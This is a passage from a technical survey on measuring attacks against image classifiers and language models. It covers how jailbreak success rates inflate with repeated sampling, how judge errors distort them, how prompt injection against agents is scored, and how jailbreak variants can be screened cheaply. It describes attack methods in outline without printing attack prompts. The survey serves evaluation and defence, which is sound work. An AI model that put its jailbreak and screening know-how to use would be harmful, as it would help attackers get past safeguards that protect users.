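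Pass marks turn the profile into a decision. If a model must keep at least 30% accuracy under every attack, model B passes and model A fails. Unlike an average, this doesn't let strength in one area compensate for weakness in another. Organisers still have to choose the marks, but each choice is visible and concerns only one kind of harm. Some attacks, though not evasion, have an obvious target. A backdoor trigger should work about as often as it does on a clean model, and the share of members an attacker identifies should be close to the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

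The disadvantage of a pass mark, say 30%, is that models with 31% and 70% accuracy get the same verdict, while a model with 29% fails. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance can decide whether a model near the mark passes. Organisers could require models to clear the mark by a margin and publish the accuracy next to the verdict. Developers may also stop improving their models once they pass, which is a reason to raise the marks over time.

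A worst-case score suits a single kind of attack, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Across different kinds of attack, it has the same problem as an average, because the results have no common unit. It can also fail to distinguish between models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the non-random defences it tested had a robustness near 0% against an adaptive white-box attacker. The paper notes that these defences may still have practical value, but a worst-case ranking would barely separate them.

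*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise called probabilistic robustness, which allows a model to fail on a small proportion of possible changes to an input. This avoids judging a model by one extremely rare failure, and it suits accidental disturbances such as sensor noise. It suits security less well, because attackers search for the rare changes that work.

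The effort an attack takes can separate models that have the same worst-case score, as in Dong and colleagues' curves of accuracy against attack strength. Effort can also be measured in the same unit for different attacks, whether hours, queries or dollars, so a benchmark could compare how hard it is to evade a model, plant a backdoor in it or copy it. However, effort doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. An easy attack that makes a photo app mislabel a dog may matter less than a difficult one that exposes medical records. Finding an attack can also take much more effort than repeating it, because once someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests, later attackers only have to copy it.

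## Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded

Every method of combining results relies on each attack having a clear outcome. An attack on an image classifier has one, because the tester compares the predicted label with the correct one. A language model's reply to a dangerous request has no single correct label. It might be a refusal, a vague overview, a story containing half the instructions, or a full answer that happens to be wrong. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. A judge therefore has to decide from each reply whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for "I can't help with that", or another language model.

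The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of model being tested. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 replies from one model, using the same instructions. The share of replies they counted as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Bin Safi repeated the test with replies from a second model, and each judge's figures for the two models differed by at most seven percentage points.

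### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates have the same fault as a study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept such a study as evidence for the new drug, however many patients took part.

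A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful only if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. Testing more prompts makes a rate more precise but satisfies neither condition.

To define the quantity, they use a threat model with three parts:

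- the success criterion, which states what kinds of reply count as undesirable for a given request
- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints

For a given attack and model, the success criterion and the distribution of goals determine a true probability of success, α. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of α. The measurement uses a judge in place of the criterion and a list of test prompts in place of the distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

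### One reply against 392

The attack success rate that researchers report is usually the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is a request, such as one for help building a phishing website. A tester can make one attempt per goal or several hundred, and more attempts raise the rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a paper that introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. The paper reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. In the paper's experiments, it sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model selected the most promising reply, and the attack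 succeeded if the judge accepted it. The GCG search ran for 500 steps, after which the model generated a single reply.

As with repeated tries against diffusion purification, if each reply succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K replies is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would score 1% with one reply per request and about 98% with 392. The 89% and the 31% don't show which attack is better, because GCG had fewer tries. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from different steps of its search.

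Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 replies for each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. This is possible because two settings can have the same average success rate but different rates for individual requests. Suppose that under one setting the model always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight, while under another it complies with every request 20% of the time. Both settings have a single-reply rate of 20%, but with 49 replies the first stays at 20% and the second rises to almost 100%.

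Repeated sampling is also a strong attack by itself. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks gave each one about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and obtained at least one success on 83% of them. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and newer models may respond differently. Still, a jailbreak that gets many attempts should have to beat the unmodified request given the same number of attempts.

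### How success grows with more attempts

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average p across requests can give a badly wrong result. For example, Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success. If that had been the chance for every goal, the success rate after a hundred attempts would have been 99% instead of 63.0%. Some goals were probably much harder to achieve than others.

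Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fit it to a small number of attempts. For a large number of attempts N, this gives:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)ᶜ

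Here n is the number of attempts made per request, and c comes from the fitted curve. A low c means many requests hardly ever succeed, so the ASR rises slowly with more attempts. If the ASR is 60% at 100 attempts and c is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

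They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than one called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Other researchers combine attempts differently. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable a jailbreak is. The table shows how much the result depends on the rule for a request that succeeds half the time.

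| Rule for three attempts | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 87.5% |
| Every attempt succeeds | 12.5% |

### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the judge correctly counts TPR × α of the replies and wrongly counts FPR × (1 − α). The expected result is the sum:

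E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear to differ.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 76% |
| Judge's FPR | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 60% | 46% |

The judge is equally accurate on both models, so a tester who checked only its accuracy would find no problem. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe replies as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. In the same paper, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a language model judge, which reverses the order.

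False positives distort results most when the attacker gets many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a check of the 20 hardest prompts in a repeated-sampling test. Almost all the supposed jailbreaks were errors by the judge, which wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies. At that rate, a model that never complied would appear to fail on about half of all requests after 50 replies to each, and on more than 99% after 392. The 83% from plain resampling may also include some such errors.

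*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human raters checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text says that 78% were harmful, but its counts and its description of the ratings support the lower figure.) In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt, went from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for these false positives.

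The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than a coin flip. They probably do better in ordinary use, because the test left out every reply that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The judges were also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously, which is more worrying because it means that taking a vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem.

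Judges can also miss real successes. In Bin Safi's tests, the three smallest judges, with eight or nine billion parameters, tended to label harmful answers as "evasive" when the attack had framed them as a story or a historical account. One of them found no compliance in the second model's 900 replies, though a small human check suggested a rate of about 28%. That judge still agreed with a stronger one on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals that both recognised. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of replies under each label, since readers who saw 180 evasive replies and no compliant ones would know to look more closely.

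Even a stronger judge is inconsistent on individual replies. When Bin Safi ran such a judge three times on the first model's replies, its verdicts disagreed on 12.1% of them, although its overall rate changed by only 0.4 points. The overall rate can therefore be stable even when the verdict on a particular jailbreak is unreliable.

Some disagreements are about the success criterion. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) instead break a reply into steps and check whether they are correct, which reclassifies many earlier successes as failures. The first criterion suits tests of whether safety training works, and the second suits tests of how much practical help an attacker gets. A benchmark can use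 either, but it shouldn't compare success rates based on different criteria.

### Correcting the measured rate

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for α. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate for model G is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. For model H, it is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), also 50%. If the judge had flagged 30% of model G's replies, the corrected rate would be zero, because false positives alone would account for those flags.

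To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also labelled. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected figure. With 100 real successes and 100 failures in the sample, the corrected figure for model G would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 59%, even if the judge had labelled an unlimited number of test replies. A difference of a few points between two models would be too small to tell them apart.

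Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and using them for all models saves work, and Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. If the rates differ, the correction can make the estimate worse. For example, applying model G's error rates to model H gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected 46%.

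Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from judges marking exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model but by only 0.09 for another. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for every model indicated with high confidence that the better model was worse. Testers therefore need human labels for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend checking the judge separately for each jailbreak method, because some attacks produce strange text that judges misread.

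*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes adjusting a benchmark's pass mark for the judge's errors instead of adjusting the score. Suppose a model passes if at most 10% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (its TPR) and 30% of failed ones (its FPR). The equivalent limit on the measured success rate is 0.30 + (0.90 − 0.30) × 0.10, or 36%. The test also has to allow for sampling error.

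No correction can make up for a judge that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with agents handling transactions. If such a judge finds no failures, the true failure rate could be almost anything, and only human checks can narrow it down.

### Test prompts that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate isn't meaningful if the prompts are unsuitable. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of them, and on more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. The adult content category, for instance, included a request for tips on using dating apps and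 a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt and arguably for seven, but clearly not for the other two. Many of the borderline prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, without giving enough detail for it to do so. The earlier paper had concluded that models were especially vulnerable in this category, but these prompts can't support that conclusion.

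Comparisons between categories are doubtful even when every prompt is harmful, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. Results also varied with the source of the prompts. In Bin Safi's first set of replies, the model replied without refusing 58.1% of the time on prompts from one public collection and 42.8% on prompts from another. Adjusting for topic reduced the gap from 15.3 percentage points to 11.4, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

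### Refusals of legitimate requests

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how much a defence hinders ordinary users. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Organisers need to include legitimate requests in the test, preferably ones that resemble the attacks. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for banks, includes legitimate requests matched to its fraud attempts. It reports how many of these legitimate requests the agent completes without an unnecessary refusal or referral to a person.

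Evaluations should report requests referred to a person separately, because counting every referral as a successful defence assumes that someone will read them all and decide correctly. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, it blocked 1.51% of legitimate requests and either blocked or referred 11.70%. The filter referred 68.5% of all test requests to a person. Most of those were attacks, which made up most of the test set, so the share would be lower in everyday use.

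### Recording what agents do

An agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful, so a judge that reads only its replies may miss the attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes three levels of success. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to forward a confidential file. At the first level, the instructions change the agent's reply. At the second, they change its plan or its choice of action, for example by making it call the email tool. At the third, the file leaves the system. Published success rates may refer to any of these levels.

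Software can often check an agent's actions without a judge's opinion. Part of *PIPES* (2026) defines success as a particular sequence of tool calls. The researchers fixed this definition before testing any defence, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. *HarnessRisk* (2026) collects a fuller record, including the conversation, tool calls, changed files, stored memory and network activity. An agent's claim to have finished a task doesn't count without the required output.

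Testers also need to record whether the agent completed the user's own task. In *HarnessRisk*, the user's task and the attack can both succeed in the same run. Such an attack may be especially hard to notice because the user gets the expected result. *ActGov* (2026) reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

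A low attack success rate (ASR) may also mean that the agent lacked the skill to reach the malicious content. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, leaves out such runs. If 40 of 100 runs end before the agent reaches the content and the attack succeeds in 30 of the other 60, the ASR is 50% instead of the 30% it would be over all runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) adds a separate rate for runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

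These adjustments matter on long tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent under attack completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks of about six steps. However, if failed runs are left out, a weak agent's score comes mostly from easy tasks, so two agents' scores may cover different tasks. Evaluators can avoid having to choose by reporting the attack success rate both with and without failed runs, along with the number of runs excluded.

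Some attacks take effect only after the test has ended. An agent might store a malicious instruction in its memory and act on it weeks later. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. *HarnessRisk* does record whether an attack has changed an agent's lasting memory, which would at least reveal the first step.

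### What to report with every success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the stored results from earlier experiments weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A shared benchmark should therefore keep the verdict on every reply and publish the following fields with each rate. Several come from Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations and Bin Safi's list of eight items for jailbreak studies.

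| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The written rule, including how it treats partial or incorrect answers |
| Goals | The number and source of the requests, and how someone checked that complying would be harmful |
| Target | The model version, hidden instructions, filters and sampling settings |
| Attack | The method, and whether the attacker tuned it on the same model and requests |
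| Attempts | The number per goal, the rule for combining them, and the result of resampling unmodified requests equally often |
| Judge | The exact version, its instructions, the number of calls per reply and the count for each label |
| Judge errors | The TPR and FPR for each model and attack, and the number of human labels behind them |
| Result | The raw rate and the corrected rate, with a confidence interval |
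| Legitimate requests | The share refused and the share referred to a person |
| Invalid runs | The number of crashes and of runs that never reached the attack, and whether the rate includes them |
| Agents | The level of success, the action taken, and the share of user tasks completed with and without an attack |

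## What testing costs and how to spend less

Extra attempts, human labels and checks on the judge all make results more reliable, and somebody has to pay for them. The cost of running the attacks is a product:

models × attacks × strengths × inputs × passes or queries per input × price per pass or query

Judging and expert time add to the total. Because the factors multiply, a benchmark can be expensive even when each factor looks small. Dai and colleagues' benchmark took 2,880 evaluations, and they name running time as an obstacle to testing large networks and using ImageNet.

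The table applies the formula to two benchmarks from 2026. The first is the image benchmark by Scionis and colleagues. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, a test of commercial language models by the research organisation FAR.AI. The goals in FAR.AI's test are requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the attacks are 1,500 jailbreak variants, each a fixed combination of known techniques.

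| Factor | Image benchmark | Language-model benchmark, every variant on every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 4 |
| Attacks | 4 sets, one per norm | 1,500 variants |
| Strengths | 1, because the attacks look for the smallest change | 1 |
| Inputs | 1,000 images | 360 goals |
| Passes or queries | Up to 12,000 passes per image | 1 conversation per goal |
| Total | Up to 1.44 billion passes | 2.16 million conversations |
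| Judging | A comparison of labels | 3 calls to a judge model per reply, or about 6.5 million |

At an assumed two cents per conversation, the language-model test would cost $43,200, not counting judging. Timm and colleagues considered the full test too expensive and screened the variants instead.

The cost of expert time is harder to estimate. Two outside specialists rated each of the 180 most technical goals, and an experienced tester put together 500 of the variants by hand. Five people labelled 600 replies to check the judge, labelled 120 of them a second time, and re-examined 84 on which the judge and the first label disagreed. Testers can reuse the goals and variants for later models, which spreads the cost. Reusing the labels is riskier because a judge's error rates can differ between models. Only one of the four models that produced the labelled replies is among the four flagship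 models in the main results.

### How long AutoAttack takes

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, timed AutoAttack on a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD. AutoAttack took 65 times as long as a 20-step PGD attack, and a version that targets each wrong class in turn took 100 times as long as the same PGD attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, used such class-by-class attacks in its tests.

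The longer tests measure robustness more accurately. On a network of this kind, robust accuracy was 51.14% under PGD, 46.43% under AutoAttack and 46.12% under the class-by-class version. A developer who ran only PGD, the one-minute test, would have overstated the network's robustness by about five percentage points.

### Skipping inputs that are already broken

AutoAttack saves time by skipping images that the model has already misclassified. In the earlier example with 100 images, the four attacks ran on 85, 55, 51 and 50 of them, which makes 241 runs instead of 400. Skipping doesn't change the final score, because one misclassification is enough to count an image as a failure. Gao and colleagues calculate that if no attack succeeded and no images could be skipped, AutoAttack would take 109 times as long as PGD, and the class-by-class version would take 440 times as long.

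This is the safest way to save computing, but the tester no longer learns how each attack would have done alone, so the results can't show which attacks are redundant or how difficult each one is. It also saves the least on the most robust models, because most of their images survive to the last attack.

The order of the attacks also affects how long testing takes. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) runs a fast attack called SDF, limited to ten steps, before AutoAttack's usual four. This made the whole suite up to twice as fast and saved more time at larger perturbation budgets. The original four attacks still run on any inputs where SDF fails, so the suite is no weaker.

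### Testing fewer inputs

A smaller sample makes the score less precise. If a model has a robust accuracy of p on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Inputs | Margin at 70% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench guidelines call for all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a fixed set of 5,000 for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000, which is enough to distinguish models whose scores are ten points apart but not models with nearly equal scores.

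Comparisons are more precise when every model is tested on the same inputs. Suppose two models with about 70% robust accuracy get different results on 10% of the images. With 1,000 shared images, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about two percentage points, compared with about four if each model is tested on its own random 1,000.

A tester who is short of money should usually cut the number of inputs before the strength of the attacks. A smaller sample increases sampling error, but that error can go in either direction, and the tester can calculate its likely size. Weak attacks always make the model look more robust than it is, by an unknown amount.

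The exception is the search for rare failures. If none of n random trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of their variants at random from more than 100 million possible combinations. If none of the 1,000 worked against a model, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000 jailbreaks, might still work.

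### Using fewer steps

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a quarter of the CIFAR images, cuts AutoAttack's steps from 100 to 40 and drops FAB, which was much less effective than the other attacks on the models tested. With fewer images and steps, the remaining gradient attacks need a tenth of the computation. The resulting scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

However, the half point comes from a comparison with models that already have a full score, and a new defence could react quite differently to a shorter attack. The ensemble diversity defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined seemed to resist a ten-step attack but collapsed under 100 steps. Their test checks whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped. It takes almost no compute, so anyone who shortens an attack should run it.

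Some methods stop attacking difficult images early. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that makes good use of a fixed number of steps by discarding images that look hard to attack and spending the steps on the others. But every discarded image counts as robust, so the method could overstate the robustness of a defence that only slows the attack down. Cinà and colleagues found a similar weakness in VFGA, which is very fast because it stops early but is much less effective on more complex models.

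### Using fewer attacks

Gao and colleagues saved time by trying fewer target classes. Each CIFAR-100 image has 99 wrong classes, and trying them all is slow. Their minimum-margin attack tries only the three wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities, in turn, and stops when one succeeds. On CIFAR-100, this was 99.5% as effective as trying every class and took 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes per image, it was 99.1% as effective and took a third of the time.

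The whole attack took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. On the network with PGD adversarial training, it measured a robust accuracy of 46.69%, about 0.6 points above the class-by-class version of AutoAttack. On a network trained against a different attack, the gap was 1.5 points. These errors are small for so much time saved, but the attack relies on gradients and includes no black-box attack. In Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES run, Square Attack broke many images that the gradient attacks had missed, which shows the danger of relying on gradients alone.

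Dai and colleagues similarly reduced their testing. For the three ℓp norms, they ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving out Square Attack, because they were already running 60 tests of this type on each model. To study the effects of network size and training data, they used attacks that needed even less computation, and they warn that those scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

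Scionis and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty set. At each step, it compares the gains from giving each attack more passes through the network and picks the change that moves the results furthest toward the attack frontier per extra pass. For example, it would choose a two-point gain in optimality for 400 passes over a three-point gain for 1,000. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes because running them for longer rarely helped.

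The algorithm used 17 models to produce sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image for each norm. The table shows how many of 13 other models each set matched or beat AutoAttack on. AutoAttack needs up to 7,566 passes per image at one budget.

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The comparison covers the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, which suits attacks that look for the smallest change. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so the researchers had to reconstruct its curve from runs at ten budgets. The new sets are also limited to gradient attacks. Most usefully, each set contains the smaller ones, so a tester can run 4,000 passes on every model and later resume the same run for the models that look strong.

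### RDI and other proxies

A proxy is a quick measurement that is supposed to track robustness without an attack. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose the Robustness Difference Index, which measures how clearly a model separates its classes. The tester runs ordinary inputs through the model and records the values in a layer near the end of the network, so that each input becomes a point. Inputs that the model puts in the same class form a cluster. The index compares two distances:

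- IntraD, the average distance from the points to the centre of their own cluster
- InterD, the average distance from the cluster centres to the centre of them all

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

If InterD is 5 and IntraD is 2, RDI is 3/5, or 0.6. The maximum is 1. The reasoning is that tight, widely separated clusters leave most inputs far from a boundary between classes, so an attacker has to change an input more to get it misclassified.

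RDI took 4.43 seconds on average and a PGD attack took 133.39 seconds, which gives the 30-fold speed-up. On AlexNet, a small, old network, RDI was only about three times faster. The PGD attacks used 10 to 40 steps, so RDI should save far more time when compared with AutoAttack.

On five image datasets and one of spoken commands, with five to seven models each, RDI reportedly ranked the models in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under attack. But some of the attacks were very weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting value, although the budget was 0.1. The networks, which apparently had no defence, kept between 9% and 27% accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a similar attack reduced an undefended network to 0% at a budget of about 0.031. RDI may therefore have predicted which models best resist a weak attack,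 when a strong one would have broken them all.

Most of the evidence for RDI comes from convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Talluri, whose Auto-ART platform uses RDI to screen models before running compute-heavy attacks, describes RDI as validated only on these networks. However, Song and colleagues also tested a vision transformer and two speech transformers, which use a different design, and RDI ranked these correctly as well. The 30-fold figure leaves out the vision transformer, and three models are little evidence that RDI works on transformers in general. RDI has no obvious meaning for a language model that writes text, because there is no fixed set of classes to separate.

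Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81 between RDI's rankings and AutoAttack's. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.82 would mean that the rankings disagree on four pairs. That is good enough for a rough overview but not for deciding which model comes first. Talluri also reports that when Auto-ART's screening step flagged gradient masking, it was right 92% of the time. For a screening step, the number of masked models it failed to flag matters more.

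A deeper problem is that the index measures distances inside the network, while the attacker's budget limits changes to the input. If a tiny change to an image moves its point inside the network a long way, wide gaps between the clusters offer little protection. Song and colleagues also suggest training models to have a high RDI as a way of improving robustness, but the index may then stop predicting how those models fare under attack.

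Unlike RDI, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs an attack, though a shallow one that needs little compute. It uses the resulting margins, meaning the correct class's lead over its rivals, to study how comparisons between models change at larger budgets. Even a shallow attack proves a weakness if it succeeds. RDI is best used to decide which models to test first, because a low RDI proves nothing.

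### Screening 1,500 jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues reduced their costs by screening variants in three stages. The 360 goals are divided equally among five risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Whether a variant advances is decided separately for each area, so one that works only on cyber requests advances only in cyber.

| Stage | Goals per risk area | Successes needed | Attempts per model if every variant took part |
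|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 | 180,000 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 | 540,000 |

Only the first stage tests all 1,500 variants, on 40 goals each, which takes 60,000 attempts. If a tenth of the 7,500 combinations of variant and risk area pass the first stage and a tenth of those pass the second, the later stages add 18,000 and 5,400 attempts. The total is then 83,400, about 15% of the 540,000 attempts in a full test. If the model were so weak that every combination passed, the three stages would take 780,000 attempts, more than the full test.

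The next table shows how likely a variant is to pass each stage, assuming that it has the same chance of success on every goal and that the goals are independent.

| True success rate | Passes stage 1 | Passes stage 2 | Passes stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 25% | 11% | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 50% | 64% | 58% | Almost never |
| 75% | 97% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

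The first stage loses only about 3% of the variants that work three-quarters of the time and removes 89% of those that work a quarter of the time. Screening works here because the early threshold of 50% is well below the final one of 75%. A first-stage threshold of six out of eight would have lost about a third of the variants that work three-quarters of the time. For its two most resistant models, the team also ran the first stage at a medium level of reasoning and planned to retest any survivors at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the cheaper medium setting should err toward letting too many variants through.

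The weak assumption is that the variants' results are independent, because every variant faces the same eight goals in a risk area. If those goals are unusually hard, all the variants will do badly and a vulnerable model may look secure. Organisers could estimate how many good variants the screen wrongly rejected by running the full test on a random 2% of the rejected combinations. With 6,750 rejections, that would take 135 × 72, or 9,720 attempts.

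Judge errors do more damage. In the labelled sample, the judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If those rates held for every variant, one that truly worked 75% of the time would appear to work 58% of the time. Its chance of passing the first stage would fall from 97% to about 79%, and it would almost never pass the third. A variant would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75% on average. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the errors are similar enough across models for the comparison to remain valid.

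The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because each one needs its own long search. These attacks are most useful against strong models, where fixed prompts stop working, so leaving them out makes the test least informative about the models that do best on it.

Screening also saves attackers money. In one case, the team estimates it would cut the cost of finding a universal jailbreak from $719 to $102.

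### What to run, and when

No developer can repeat every test after every change, so a reasonable schedule reserves the tests that take the most resources for the most important decisions.

| Occasion | Tests |
|---|---|
| During training | A short gradient attack, or RDI to spot large changes |
| Every update to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions | Attacks that worked before, a small fresh sample of others, and legitimate requests |
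| Before a release | The full suite run afresh, an adaptive round, and a human check of the judge |
| After someone publishes a new attack | That attack on every current model, alone and combined with known techniques |
| At regular intervals | A random part of the full suite on models that a company hosts |

Developers need the fastest tests during training because they run so many. Gao and colleagues point out that developers want to measure robustness after each pass through the training data so that they can keep the best version of the model. A test that takes 100 times as long as PGD is too slow for that.

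Replaying old attacks after an update is an efficient way to check whether the update has reopened a weakness. Trying 50 known jailbreaks on 40 goals takes 2,000 attempts, a thirtieth as many as FAR.AI's first stage. The schedule also includes some new attacks, because if all the old ones fail, the developer learns only that those particular prompts don't work.

Each release needs the full test in every risk area, because a new version can improve in one area and get worse in another. Timm and colleagues found this with two successive versions of Grok. The biological jailbreaks that had worked on the older version failed on the newer one, but the newer one had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four areas. They plan to update their leaderboard with each major release. Each of their two rounds of testing took place within a week, so a screened test like this need not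 delay a release by much.

When a new attack appears, developers who have stored their earlier results don't need to rerun the old attacks. But if they then change the model to stop the new attack, they have to rerun the old ones too. Regular retests are for hosted models, because a company can change a filter without announcing a new version.

### Who pays

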